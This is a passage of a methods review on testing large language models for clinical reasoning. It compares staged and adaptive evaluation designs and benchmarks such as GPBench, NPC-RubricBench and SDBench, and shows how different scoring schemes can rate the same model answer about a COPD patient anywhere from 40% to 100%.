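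The amount of guidance in a question also changes the score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues asked each question in three ways, keeping the patient's details and the scoring the same. A broad, open request lowered the quality of decisions in all 30 models, compared with a question focused on the task. A detailed, checklist-like prompt raised it, but the answers contained more claims that the record did not support and broke more safety requirements. Busy doctors tend to ask short, vague questions, so a study that uses only careful ones will probably overstate how well the model would perform in practice. A focused question is a sensible default, with a broad version also asked for some cases.

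It helps to ask the model for a diagnosis at more than one stage of a case. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* describes a test on 104 difficult cases in three steps: first the patient's account and the examination, then basic laboratory results and scans, then advanced tests such as biopsies. The best model at the first step named the main diagnosis in 42.2% of cases, and the best at the second step did so in 55.9%. General practitioners mostly work at the first step, and a single score based on the full file would not show the lower figure. Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center similarly graded diagnoses of real emergency patients at three moments between triage and admission. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), the OpenAI reasoning model they tested matched and often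 outperformed doctors.

### Independent, chained and adaptive testing

In independent testing, the researcher gives the model the correct facts at every stage, whatever it answered before. The COPD study used this design. It measures skill at one stage at a time and takes the least work of the three designs, because one reference answer per question serves every model and the raters can split the questions among themselves. It resembles a practice in which the doctor checks every answer before going on to the next question. The scores are a misleading forecast of whole consultations in a practice where the doctor accepts the model's answers, because nobody there would correct a missed diagnosis before the next stage.

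In chained testing, the model continues from its own earlier answers, so a mistake at one stage carries over into the next. *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models* uses a short chain, in which each model named its three most likely diagnoses for a vignette and then judged how urgently the patient needed care, given the vignette and its own diagnoses. Chained testing shows how far errors spread, but the answers are harder to score. If the model has diagnosed asthma in the smoker above, it may propose a treatment that is excellent for asthma but wrong for him. Raters should mark the answer against the patient's real condition, and can note separately whether it follows from the earlier mistake.

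The case writer also has more to prepare. A model that never asks for spirometry should not see the result, so the writer has to decide in advance what happens on each plausible wrong path. Scores for later stages need careful interpretation, because they depend on both the difficulty of the stage and the number of earlier errors.

Some studies combine the two designs. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, kept each model's earlier answers in the conversation but presented the published case in its fixed order. A model that had made an early mistake could therefore recover when it received the next set of facts. This is realistic for a doctor who looks up the test results anyway, but it makes early errors appear to affect later answers less than they would in a strict chain.

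In an adaptive consultation, the model starts with a complaint and has to ask for everything else. Of the three designs, only this one tests whether the model asks the right questions and knows when to stop. It also takes the most work, since the team needs a simulated patient that answers any question consistently without volunteering the diagnosis, and must check its replies. A poor final score may come from a bad question, a misread answer or a badly simulated patient, and evaluators need the full transcript to tell which. Studies on a limited budget can run independent tests on all cases, chained tests on the same cases to measure how much performance drops, and adaptive consultations on a small share of them.

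### How errors accumulate

Suppose a case has five stages, and a model gets each stage right 90% of the time if it got the previous ones right. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients.

| Stage | Score in independent testing | Patients with every answer right so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 900 |
| 2 | 90% | 810 |
| 3 | 90% | 729 |
| 4 | 90% | 656 |
| 5 | 90% | 590 |

By the end, only 59% of the patients have had correct advice throughout (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59). Testing each stage separately would give five scores of 90%, which would not show that about four in ten patients had received a wrong answer at some stage.

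A chained test, by contrast, can understate how well the model does at later stages. If the model never recovers from an error, its raw score at stage 5 is 59%, even though it is as good at that stage as at any other. The study should therefore also report the model's accuracy at each stage among the patients for whom all its earlier answers were right. At stage 5 that is 590 of 656, or 90%.

Multiplying the scores from independent tests gives only a rough forecast of the chained result, because errors tend to cluster in difficult patients. Suppose the model is always right on 80 easy patients and gets each stage right half the time on 20 hard ones. It scores 90% at every stage, and about 81 of the 100 patients have all five stages right. If each error instead fell on a different patient, the stage scores would be the same, but only 50 patients would have all five right.

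A team that has tested a model at several stages on the same patients can, without further testing, count the patients for whom it got every stage right. If the stages were tested independently, however, this count leaves out the errors that a wrong answer at one stage would cause at the next. The measure is also strict, because it excludes a patient even if the model's only mistake was forgetting to ask about the patient's family, which may do no harm.

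### General practice: GPBench

The general-practice benchmark closest to this design is GPBench, a Chinese-language test. *Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of what general practitioners do. The list covers six areas, from medical knowledge and diagnosis to the cost of care and ethics, divided into fourteen narrower skills such as recognising emergencies and deciding on referral. Ten models from 2024 and early 2025 answered multiple-choice questions, wrote diagnoses and treatment plans for clinical cases, and took histories from simulated patients. A panel of three general practitioners scored the last two parts.

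DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on the multiple-choice questions, with 82.74 out of 100, and on the written cases, with 81.80. It was also the only model to score above 70 for treatment plans. Scores for history taking were much lower, and the highest was 55.20, from OpenAI's o1-preview. In a case of abdominal pain, o1-preview did not properly explore how strong the pain was, where it spread or what set it off, all of which help to tell appendicitis from gallbladder disease.

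Li and colleagues also gave the tests to general practitioners, grouped by experience. The models mostly outscored the doctors on multiple choice. On the written cases, the best model did about as well as doctors with less than five years' experience, but in history taking every model they scored fell below that group. Testing with written cases alone would have missed how poorly the models questioned patients.

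In the written cases, models also gave diseases stages or grades that no guideline supports, such as "acute appendicitis Grade 0". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B did so in 42 of the 43 cases to which this check applied, while HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a small model trained on medical data, did so in one. However, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B omitted the grade or got it wrong in 12 of the 27 cases that needed one. Severity questions should therefore include some diseases without recognised grades, to test whether the model makes one up. The models tested in GPBench are now well behind the best, so their scores are out of date, but these errors are still worth checking for.

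### The clinical workflow: the Rao studies

A 2023 study tested ChatGPT across the clinical workflow and found it weak at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Some of the same researchers worked on the 2026 follow-up by Rao and colleagues, which used 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The questions covered differential diagnosis, tests, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous reasoning. Twenty-one models, the newest of them GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, went through every case three times, producing 16,254 answers.

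The models were again weakest at the differential diagnosis and strongest at the final diagnosis. They often gave less than fully correct answers to more than 80% of the differential questions. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer where a doctor would keep several possibilities open.

The scoring rule accounts for part of that 80% failure rate. Models wrote free text, and medical students matched it to the manual's list of options, giving full credit only if the answer included every correct option and no wrong one. Questions about possible diagnoses usually have more correct options than questions about the final one. A model that judges each option correctly 90% of the time will get two options right in 81% of questions but eight options right in only 43%. On the study's other measure, the average proportion correct, differential questions scored only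 about 8 points below questions on tests and about 21 below final diagnosis. Old and new models alike are therefore weaker at differential diagnosis, but by less than the failure rate suggests. This weakness still matters more for general practice than the good scores for final diagnosis, because most patients arrive when several explanations are possible.

The study has other limits. The cases are freely available online, and Rao and colleagues accept that the models may have seen them in training. They also tested the models with reasoning settings and web search turned off, so a doctor using the same products normally might get better answers. Susana Manso García, a general practitioner quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*, praised the design but noted that medical students did the scoring, which introduces some subjectivity.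 Only one student scored each answer, so the study cannot show how often two would have agreed.

### Six stages of cancer care

The largest test of separate stages so far, NPC-RubricBench, comes from a specialist field. Zhang, Wang and colleagues divided the hospital records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat behind the nose, into six stages of care. They tested 30 models on 941 decisions and scored the answers against 17,688 criteria written for individual patients. Each stage was tested independently, since the models received the real record up to each decision. The table gives the best score any model reached for decision quality at each stage.

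| Stage of care | Decisions tested | Best score (0–100) | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-up | 191 | 96.7 | GPT-5.1 |
| Diagnosis | 179 | 94.7 | GPT-5.1 |
| Staging | 130 | 56.0 | Gemini 3.1 |
| Treatment | 177 | 94.3 | GPT-5.1 |
| Side effects of treatment | 103 | 83.9 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
| Follow-up | 161 | 82.0 | GPT-5.1 |

All 30 models scored above their own six-stage average on diagnosis and below it on staging, where the lowest score was 8.9. In staging, outright errors were the main problem (48.2%), while in work-up and follow-up the models more often left out a decision the patient needed (33.4% and 30.4%). An evaluator who looks only for wrong statements would miss most of the mistakes at follow-up.

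Good diagnostic scores therefore did not guarantee good performance at later stages of care, though the gap partly reflects how hard the tasks were. For diagnosis, the model mostly had to confirm a disease from pathology findings. For staging, it had to use fixed rules to turn descriptions of the tumour and lymph nodes into categories. A low staging score means that the model applied those rules badly, even if its diagnosis was correct. Because these were cancer patients in specialist centres, the scores themselves do not apply to general practice.

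The pattern fits other evidence, though. In the COPD study, ChatGPT's scores fell after the diagnosis at step 5, and in the Polish study, a correct diagnosis was only weakly associated with good management. Grading COPD severity by GOLD also means applying fixed rules to measurements, so a general-practice study should score it separately.

### Making the model order the tests

Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) is the best-known adaptive test. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built it from 304 diagnostic puzzles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The model or doctor being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. Another language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case and releases a finding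 only in response to a specific request. It does not interpret results.

The Gatekeeper first replied "Not Available" when a test was missing from the published case. The team found that this gave the model a hint, because it could infer which lines of enquiry the original doctors had not followed. The Gatekeeper now makes up a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and judged that none had revealed the diagnosis. The Polish rule for unexpected questions avoids invented facts but may give the same kind of hint. For general practice, a better compromise is to write normal results for the common tests into the case beforehand, so that a clinician can check them, and to log anything the simulator has to add.

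SDBench also adds up the estimated price of the tests, because otherwise a model could look careful by ordering everything. OpenAI's o3, used on its own, diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly but spent $7,850 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has a single model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis and another against expensive tests. Using o3 with a spending limit, it diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at about $2,400 per case.

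The 21 physicians in the preprint, 17 of them in primary care, diagnosed 19.9% of their cases correctly. Each worked on as many as possible of the 56 most recent cases. Nori and colleagues barred them from searching the internet because the solutions were online, but this also took away tools that doctors use every day.

A new version of the study appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026, with a second set of more typical cases from emergency departments. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the journal cases, against 36% for physicians who could use reference materials, and 80% of the emergency cases, against 47% for physicians. Physicians without textbooks and online references scored 22% on the journal cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Access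 to references therefore raised the physicians' score by 14 percentage points, so any comparison of a model with doctors has to state what the doctors were allowed to use.

In The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King, head of Microsoft AI's health unit, explained the format by saying, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." But the patients in the journal cases are also unlike those a general practitioner sees. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of them was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the benchmark could not measure how often a system finds disease that isn't there. A generalist would also refer many of them to a specialist, and SDBench gives no credit for that. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary medicine, and on those the model's lead over the doctors falls from 47 points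 to 33. A general-practice version would have to accept "no tests, come back if it gets worse" as a correct final answer.

### Running the model

Each case needs a new session so that information about one patient doesn't carry over to the next. In independent testing, each question needs its own session. Chat products sometimes remember earlier conversations, so the researcher has to turn that feature off. In chained testing, all the questions about a case belong in one conversation. Rao and colleagues sent all earlier questions and answers again with each new request when they used a model's programming interface, and stayed in a single session when they had to use the website.

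The record of each run should include the exact model version, the date, the full prompt, the reasoning and randomness settings, and any tools, such as web search. A name like "GPT-5" is not enough, because a company can change the model behind it. If the aim is to help a practice choose a product, the test should use the same settings as the doctors will. Rao and colleagues turned reasoning and search off, which is better suited to a controlled comparison of models.

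Asking every question several times shows how much a model's answers vary. Suppose two models each average 80% on 100 cases. The first always gets the same 80 cases right, while the second has an 80% chance of being right on every case, so it gets only about 51 cases right three times in a row. A doctor who asks once does equally well with either model. Asking again will often reveal the second model's mistakes, and taking the majority of three answers would raise its score to about 90%, but repeating the question would never reveal the first model's mistakes. A study should therefore report both the average over all runs and the share of cases that were right every time.

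Running a model again on the same cases does not increase the number of patients, and neither does asking more questions about each patient. Rao and colleagues compared reasoning models with other models by treating the three runs of each model as separate observations, which gave them 63 data points from 21 models. The reasoning models scored higher (0.76 against 0.67 on the study's combined score), but the very small p-value overstates how certain the difference is because each model is counted three times.

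Some outputs will be unusable because the model refuses, stops mid-sentence, ignores the instructions or keeps asking questions without committing to a diagnosis. These count as failures, because they would not have helped a doctor. If a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly and gives 20 unusable outputs, its accuracy is 75% when those outputs are counted and 83% (150 of 180) when they are dropped. A lost connection is not the model's fault, so the researcher can resend the question as long as the study reports how often this happened. Researchers have to set these rules before the first run, along with a limit on how many questions the model can ask in an adaptive consultation.

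In GPBench, Li and colleagues left DeepSeek-R1 out of the history-taking results because it had largely failed to follow the instructions, so those scores cover only nine of the ten models. DeepSeek-R1 was the best model on the other two parts. A reader looking for the strongest system overall would therefore pick the one that could not complete the interview, and its absence from the chart is easy to overlook. Similarly, Rao and colleagues did not score image questions for models that cannot read images, so those models were compared with the others on a somewhat different set of questions.

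### One score for all the stages

Rao and colleagues proposed the PrIME-LLM score as a single number for ranking models, because they found that a plain average hid uneven performance. They plot a model's five scores on the five spokes of a wheel, join the points, and divide the area inside by the area for a perfect model. A balanced model is meant to score higher than an uneven one with the same average.

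The geometry does not guarantee this. The area depends on the products of neighbouring scores, and the result is the average of those five products. A model with 0.8 at every stage gets 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. A model with three adjacent perfect scores and two scores of 0.5 also averages 0.8, but it gets (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.65. If the two weak stages are not neighbours, the same five scores give 0.60. The ranking of models can therefore depend on the order of the spokes.

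PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, a wider spread than plain accuracy, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Most of the extra spread comes from multiplying scores by each other, since squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, so PrIME-LLM added little information beyond accuracy.

A more serious problem with any overall score is that a strong stage can offset a weak one. On NPC-RubricBench, Gemini 3.1 scored 75.4 overall and DeepSeek V4 Pro Think scored 74.3, but Gemini led by 88.1 to 75.6 on choosing tests and DeepSeek led by 83.7 to 69.4 on treatment. GPT-5.1 had the highest overall score, 85.6, but scored 54.2 on staging. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found these differences by scoring each stage separately. A practice that wants help with prescribing would choose differently from one that wants help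 with ordering tests.

A total score also depends on how the stages are weighted. Equal weights make a missed follow-up date count as much as a missed cancer, and weighting by the number of questions gives the most weight to whichever stage the case writers found easiest to ask about. It is better to publish each stage's score with its confidence interval and to set a minimum score for the stages where failure is dangerous. If a study needs a single figure, the share of patients for whom every stage was right is easier to interpret than an area or an average, provided the stage scores are shown beside it.

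## Scoring the quality of free-text answers

Every stage score depends on a scoring scheme, the set of rules a physician uses to turn a written answer into a number or category. The same answer can get a nearly perfect rating under one scheme and a mediocre one under another.

### Overall ratings by domain

In the simplest schemes, a physician reads the whole answer and gives one mark for each of a few qualities, or domains. Zhang and colleagues used four domains with three levels each. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, the Polish study, used two domains, diagnostic workup and initial treatment, with five levels from 1 (Excellent) to 5 (Very Poor). The lower levels had written descriptions, or anchors. Adequate (3) meant that the tests or treatment met the patient's main needs, Poor (4) meant important omissions or questionable choices, and Very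 Poor (5) meant critical under-investigation or a treatment very likely to make the patient worse.

Domain ratings work at any stage of care, need no preparation for individual cases and let physicians penalize faults that nobody foresaw. But a single mark does not record what was wrong, so a 4 for treatment could mean a missing drug or an unsuitable one. Physicians also have to rely on their own idea of a perfect answer, which may differ from one physician to another.

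More detailed anchors reduce this problem. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes seven domains, each with five levels and a written anchor for every level. It separates accuracy from completeness, so an error-free answer can still score badly for what it leaves out. An answer that leaves out one critical element, weakening the conclusion, earns a 2 for completeness, and one that leaves out only supporting steps earns a 3. The quality of the reasoning alone takes four marks, so a physician using every domain would give at least ten marks per answer. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether physicians using the rubric agree with each other.

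### The Bond scale for lists of diagnoses

Many studies score a list of possible diagnoses by how close it comes to the patient's final diagnosis, often using a scale from W. F. Bond and colleagues' 2012 comparison of diagnostic programs. The descriptions below follow the wording in *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023).

| Score | Meaning |
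|---|---|
| 5 | The list includes the correct diagnosis |
| 4 | The list includes something very close to it |
| 3 | The list includes something closely related that might have helped to find it |
| 2 | The list includes something related that would probably not have helped |
| 0 | Nothing on the list is close |

The original scale has no score of 1, but McDuff and colleagues used a version whose lowest score is 1 instead of 0. Suppose a model scores 5 on 60 cases and gets the lowest score on the other 40. Its average is 3.0 on the original scale and 3.4 on the variant. The share of lists that score 5 is the same on both, so it is better to report than the average.

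The Bond scale is quick to use because the physician needs only the final diagnosis and gives one mark. In the published version of the McDuff study, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, a single specialist reviewed all five lists for each case.

The order of the list has no effect on the score. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient with a rarer skin infection, *Erysipelothrix*, for whom OpenAI's o1-preview listed anthrax first and the correct infection third. The list still scored 5. Longer lists also have a better chance of including the right answer. The model that McDuff and colleagues tested included the correct diagnosis in its ten suggestions in 59% of cases, but put it first in only 29%. A study should therefore fix the length of the list in advance and report how often the first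 diagnosis was right.

Wrong diagnoses on the list do not lower the score either. In *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, which predates today's language models, three doctors, two of them GPs, instead rated whole lists as poor, okay, good or excellent. They could rate a list poor if it included diseases unrelated to the symptoms. McDuff and colleagues kept the Bond scale and added separate ratings for how appropriate and how comprehensive the list was.

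*Performance evaluation of large language models*, a study of emergency patients, scored the main diagnosis from 0 to 2. An answer earned 1 point if it was nearly right and the difference would not have changed treatment, or if it named several main diagnoses and only one was correct. Under that rule, the COPD study's three GPT-4 answers that added wrong diagnoses would probably have earned 1 point each, raising GPT-4's score from the reported 76% to 82% (41 of 50 points).

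The Bond scale suits the diagnosis stage, provided that someone has established the final diagnosis. Many patients in general practice never get a final diagnosis, so there is nothing to compare the list of suggested diagnoses with.

### The 19-point scheme for diagnostic reasoning

Goh and colleagues adapted a teaching exercise called structured reflection to score doctors' reasoning as well as their diagnosis. The doctor fills in a grid with three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

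| Part of the answer | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible diagnoses | Up to 1 for each plausible one | 3 |
| Findings that support them | 0 to 2 for each diagnosis | 6 |
| Findings that oppose them | 0 to 2 for each diagnosis | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 for the most correct, 1 for a plausible or too general one | 2 |
| Next steps | 0 to 2 for all steps together | 2 |

The descriptions of the last row conflict. Brodeur and colleagues, who reused the scheme, report 0 to 2 points for each of up to three steps, which would bring the total to 23. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the total as 19, which is possible only if the steps share 2 points between them. Anyone who adopts the scheme has to settle this first, because it affects how much the choice of tests counts toward the total.

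Twelve of the 19 points are for findings, so the scheme captures how well an answer uses the facts of the case but gives much less weight to a correct final diagnosis. An otherwise perfect answer with a plausible but wrong final diagnosis would still score 18 out of 19 (95%). Buckley and colleagues found real examples of wrong answers scoring well when they showed GPT-5 only the opening words of cases and had a language model trained on physicians' marks score the answers. They print four answers that earned at least 80% of the points from 50 or fewer tokens of text (50 tokens are about 40 words). Three of the four lists did not contain the patient's actual disease.

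The physician makes eleven decisions per answer, and the team has to agree beforehand on which diagnoses and findings count. Goh and colleagues tried the scheme on 65 completed cases from 13 pilot participants and refined it before the trial. The scheme suits the diagnosis stage and, to a lesser extent, the choice of tests, but it does not score treatment. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, which compared Polish and English versions of the same vignettes, used the method as the starting point for a wider assessment that includes urgency and the suitability of the tests.

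### R-IDEA, a 10-point scheme for written reasoning

Medical teachers developed R-IDEA to judge the notes that trainee doctors write when they admit a patient to hospital. The R stands for "revised" and the other letters for the four parts that are scored. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) uses an adapted version, with 0 to 4 points for the interpretive summary of the patient and 0 to 2 each for the differential diagnosis, the explanation of the reasoning and the alternatives considered. A total of 6 or more counts as high-quality reasoning.

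R-IDEA needs four marks per answer and no new key for each case. It also works when information arrives in stages, and Brodeur and colleagues applied it at four stages in each of 20 cases, from the first triage information to the test results. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, point out that the scheme measures how well the reasoning is written down. It does not show whether that reasoning produced the conclusion. This is a particular concern with language models, which can write a convincing explanation for an answer they reached some other way.

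Teams can shorten the scheme when they have many texts to score. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, clinicians at two American hospitals rated only the differential diagnosis and the explanation, each on a three-level scale. Even the full version has no marks for treatment or follow-up, so it does not cover a whole care pathway.

### Answer keys for individual cases

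An answer key lists what a good answer to a particular case should contain and gives points for each item. The clearest example from general practice is in *ChatGPT (GPT-4) versus doctors on complex cases* (Arvidsson, Gunnarsson and colleagues, *BMJ Open*, 2024), which used all 48 written cases from the Swedish family medicine specialist examination from 2017 to 2022. Many of the cases combine several possible diseases with social problems, addiction or legal questions, and require answers of several paragraphs.

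The Swedish Association of General Practice publishes a short guide to the main points of a good answer for each case, but not its detailed marking rules. A specialist in general practice turned each guide into true-or-false criteria worth up to 10 points per case, consulting official Swedish guidelines where the guide was vague. Two doctors from a group of three then scored each answer, and the team averaged their totals.

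The August 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 4.5 points, compared with 6.0 for randomly chosen answers from doctors who had sat the examination and 7.2 for the answers the examiners had chosen as the best. In one case, GPT-4 scored 2.75 points below the best answer because it mentioned one fewer important diagnosis and two fewer aspects of treatment and follow-up. A rater giving only an overall mark could not have traced the gap so exactly. When GPT-4o came out, a single rater scored all the groups again. GPT-4o scored 0.7 points higher than GPT-4 but 0.7 points lower than the randomly chosen doctors, though both models are now long out of date.

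The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers and not from the raters, was 0.92 for the averaged totals. Arvidsson and colleagues attribute this to the detailed keys. They also sorted every criterion by subject, such as history, tests or referral, so they could report a separate result for each subject from a single long answer. GPT-4 lagged behind the randomly selected doctors particularly in suggesting diagnoses, examinations, laboratory tests and referrals, and on legal matters. A team that cannot ask a separate question for every stage could sort its criteria in the same way.

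The Swedish keys did not penalize superfluous advice, which Arvidsson and colleagues name as a limitation. If a key gives one point for each of three tests, an answer that orders twenty tests can score higher than a careful answer that orders two of the three. A key can also omit good advice that its writer did not think of. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend giving credit for a different but defensible route to the same decisions.

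Keys can also give points for advice that would fit almost any patient. Buckley and colleagues used such keys to score GPT-5 on five questions about treatment and other management decisions. It earned at least 80% of the points on four of them after reading 50 tokens or fewer of the case, and on three of those after ten. In ten tokens it had read little more than that the patient was a 50-year-old woman with cirrhosis, but it also had the question, which was whether to drain fluid from her abdomen and chest. A simple precaution is to give the model each question without the case and score the reply. If it does well, the key or the question needs rewriting.

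### Lists of met or not-met criteria

The Swedish keys already consisted of true-or-false statements. A full criterion list also includes things an answer should not contain, and each statement covers one thing a rater can check. In HealthBench, a large test built from conversations about health, physicians write such criteria for each conversation and weight each one, with negative weights for harmful content.

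In their review of existing schemes, Jiang and colleagues recommend turning rating scales into yes-or-no items wherever possible. A physician who marks "advises the patient to stop smoking" as not met also records why the answer lost a point. Yes-or-no items suit treatment and follow-up especially well, because good care at those stages consists of several separate actions, but they can miss faults in the answer as a whole. An answer may meet every criterion and still bury the important advice under trivia, or recommend a drug in one paragraph and advise against it in the next.

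Most of the work comes before scoring starts, when clinicians write and check the criteria. The table compares the work each kind of scheme involves.

| Scheme | Preparation | Decisions per answer | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain ratings | One set of anchors for the study | 2 to 10 or more | Any stage |
| Bond scale | A final diagnosis for each case | 1 | Diagnosis |
| 19-point scheme | Acceptable diagnoses and findings for each case | 11 | Diagnosis, choice of tests |
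| R-IDEA | Training in one general scheme | 4 | Explaining a diagnosis |
| Answer key | A key for each case | Often 5 to 15 | Treatment, follow-up, whole consultations |
| Criterion list | Criteria for each case, including faults | Often 10 to 60 | Any stage, especially treatment |

Two raters scoring 500 answers make 1,000 decisions with the Bond scale, 11,000 with the 19-point scheme and 25,000 with a list of 25 criteria. Scoring time grows more slowly than the number of decisions, because reading an answer takes the same time under every scheme and checking a clear criterion takes only seconds.

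### One answer under six schemes

The invented smoker from the COPD example shows how far the verdicts can differ. The model has all his findings up to the diagnosis stage, including an oxygen saturation of 94%, an FEV1/FVC ratio of 0.58 after a bronchodilator and an FEV1 of 45% of the expected value. The question is what he has, what else it could be and what to do now. Suppose the model replies:

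> This 64-year-old man has smoked for 40 pack-years, has a productive morning cough and is breathless on the stairs. His ratio of 0.58 after a bronchodilator shows lasting obstruction. The most likely diagnosis is COPD, stage 3. Asthma could also cause cough and obstruction, but in asthma the ratio often returns to normal after a bronchodilator. Heart failure could cause breathlessness, but his heart sounds are normal and his ankles are not swollen. I would arrange a blood count, an ECG and an arterial blood gas test, start a long-acting bronchodilator combined with an inhaled steroid, and see him in three months.

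The answer scores 5 out of 5 on the Bond scale because COPD is on the list.

The answer scores 9 out of 10 on R-IDEA. It gets 3 of 4 points for the summary, which leaves out the oxygen saturation and the FEV1 figure, and full marks for the other three parts.

On the 19-point scheme, the answer earns 3 points for its three plausible diagnoses. The supporting findings earn 5 of 6 because the case for heart failure is weak. The opposing findings earn 4 of 6 because the answer offers none against COPD. The final diagnosis earns both points. The next steps earn 1 of 2 because a saturation of 94% doesn't call for an arterial blood gas test, which means taking blood from an artery. The total is 15 out of 19, or 79%.

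An answer key in the Swedish manner might look like this.

| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Names COPD as the most likely diagnosis | 2 | 2 |
| Grades the obstruction as stage 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Names heart disease as another possible cause | 1 | 1 |
| Offers help to stop smoking | 2 | 0 |
| Starts a long-acting bronchodilator | 1 | 1 |
| Offers vaccination | 1 | 0 |
| Offers a supervised exercise programme (pulmonary rehabilitation) | 1 | 0 |
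| Names the symptoms that should bring him back early | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5 |

The answer loses no points here for the blood gas test or the steroid. A criterion list could count the same eight statements equally and add two more, that the answer orders no needless tests and that it starts no steroid unless a history of exacerbations or a blood result supports it. The answer fails both of these and meets 4 of the 10 criteria.

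On the COPD study's scale of 1 to 3, a strict rater could give the answer 2 for scientific correctness, because of the steroid, and 1 for content, because it leaves out help to stop smoking. The same rater could give it 3 for comprehension, retrieval and reasoning, and 3 for absence of bias.

The same answer has scored 100%, 90%, 79%, 50% and 40%, depending on the scheme, and has received domain marks ranging from the lowest possible to the highest. The choice of scheme can also decide which of two models scores higher. A second answer might name only COPD, support it with the right findings, give the stage and cover every treatment item in the key. It would earn 9 of 10 points on the key, against 5 for the first answer. On the 19-point scheme, it would get 1 point for its one diagnosis, 2 for supporting findings and 2 for the final diagnosis, a total of 5 against 15 for the first answer.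 A doctor should prefer the second answer for help with treatment, but the first when unsure of the diagnosis.

### Common faults in scoring schemes

When one domain covers several qualities, a low mark does not show which of them caused it. In the COPD study, a 2 for comprehension, retrieval and reasoning shows that one of the three was wrong, but not which one. An answer scores 1 for content if it gives harmful advice or if it leaves out something highly relevant, although a doctor would want to handle these very differently. No level fits an answer with a mildly inappropriate suggestion, such as a needless blood test. The suggestion is not bad enough for a 1, but a 2 requires that nothing is inappropriate, so each rater has to decide how to score the answer.

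Levels can also overlap. *ClinDEF* (2025), a benchmark of simulated consultations, gives up to 10 points for the list of possible diagnoses. A list of two diagnoses without a dangerous condition that the doctor must rule out fits the description for 6 points, but another rule gives 0 for overlooking the most dangerous diagnosis. Trying a scheme on a few awkward answers before the study starts will usually expose such conflicts.

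Scales with few levels often cannot distinguish between good answers. Brodeur and colleagues rated o1-preview's plans for further tests from 0 to 2, and 87.5% received a 2. One of these plans proposed more than ten tests and scans for a patient with low phosphate. A plan with only the three or four necessary tests would also have received a 2, so the scale could not measure the restraint that general practice requires.

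Scores can cluster at the top of longer scales too. On R-IDEA, o1-preview had perfect scores on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 47 for GPT-4, 28 for senior physicians and 16 for trainees. The scheme separated trainees from senior physicians well enough, but a model better than o1-preview could improve on only two responses. Buckley and colleagues excluded the test-plan scores from their automated scoring experiments because so many were at the top. When a pilot produces mostly top marks, the team needs harder cases or finer criteria. The pilot should include answers from weak models as well as strong ones, because the team cannot tell from excellent answers alone whether the scheme detects poor ones.

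### Turning ranks into percentages

The levels of a rating scale are ranks. Excellent is better than Good, and Good is better than Adequate, but nothing in the scale says by how much. The Polish study nevertheless converted its verdicts into a score out of 100:

Normalised score = 100 × (5 − mean verdict) / 4

Mean scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 become 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0. The formula treats each step down the scale as equally bad, as the Polish team acknowledges. But in the team's anchors, an answer that drops from Poor to Very Poor goes from a questionable treatment to one that will probably harm the patient, while the difference between Excellent and Good may be a minor refinement.

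Suppose one model gets a Good for every patient, and another gets an Excellent for three patients in four and a Very Poor for the fourth. Both have a mean verdict of 2 and a score of 75, but the second model gives one patient in four a dangerous plan.

In a milder case from the study's own results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 62.9 for initial treatment, slightly ahead of the physicians at 61.2. The distribution of verdicts was less favorable to Gemini.

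| Verdict on initial treatment | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent (1) | 31.3% | 31.0% |
| Good (2) | 21.3% | 16.0% |
| Adequate (3) | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Poor (4) | 9.3% | 20.3% |
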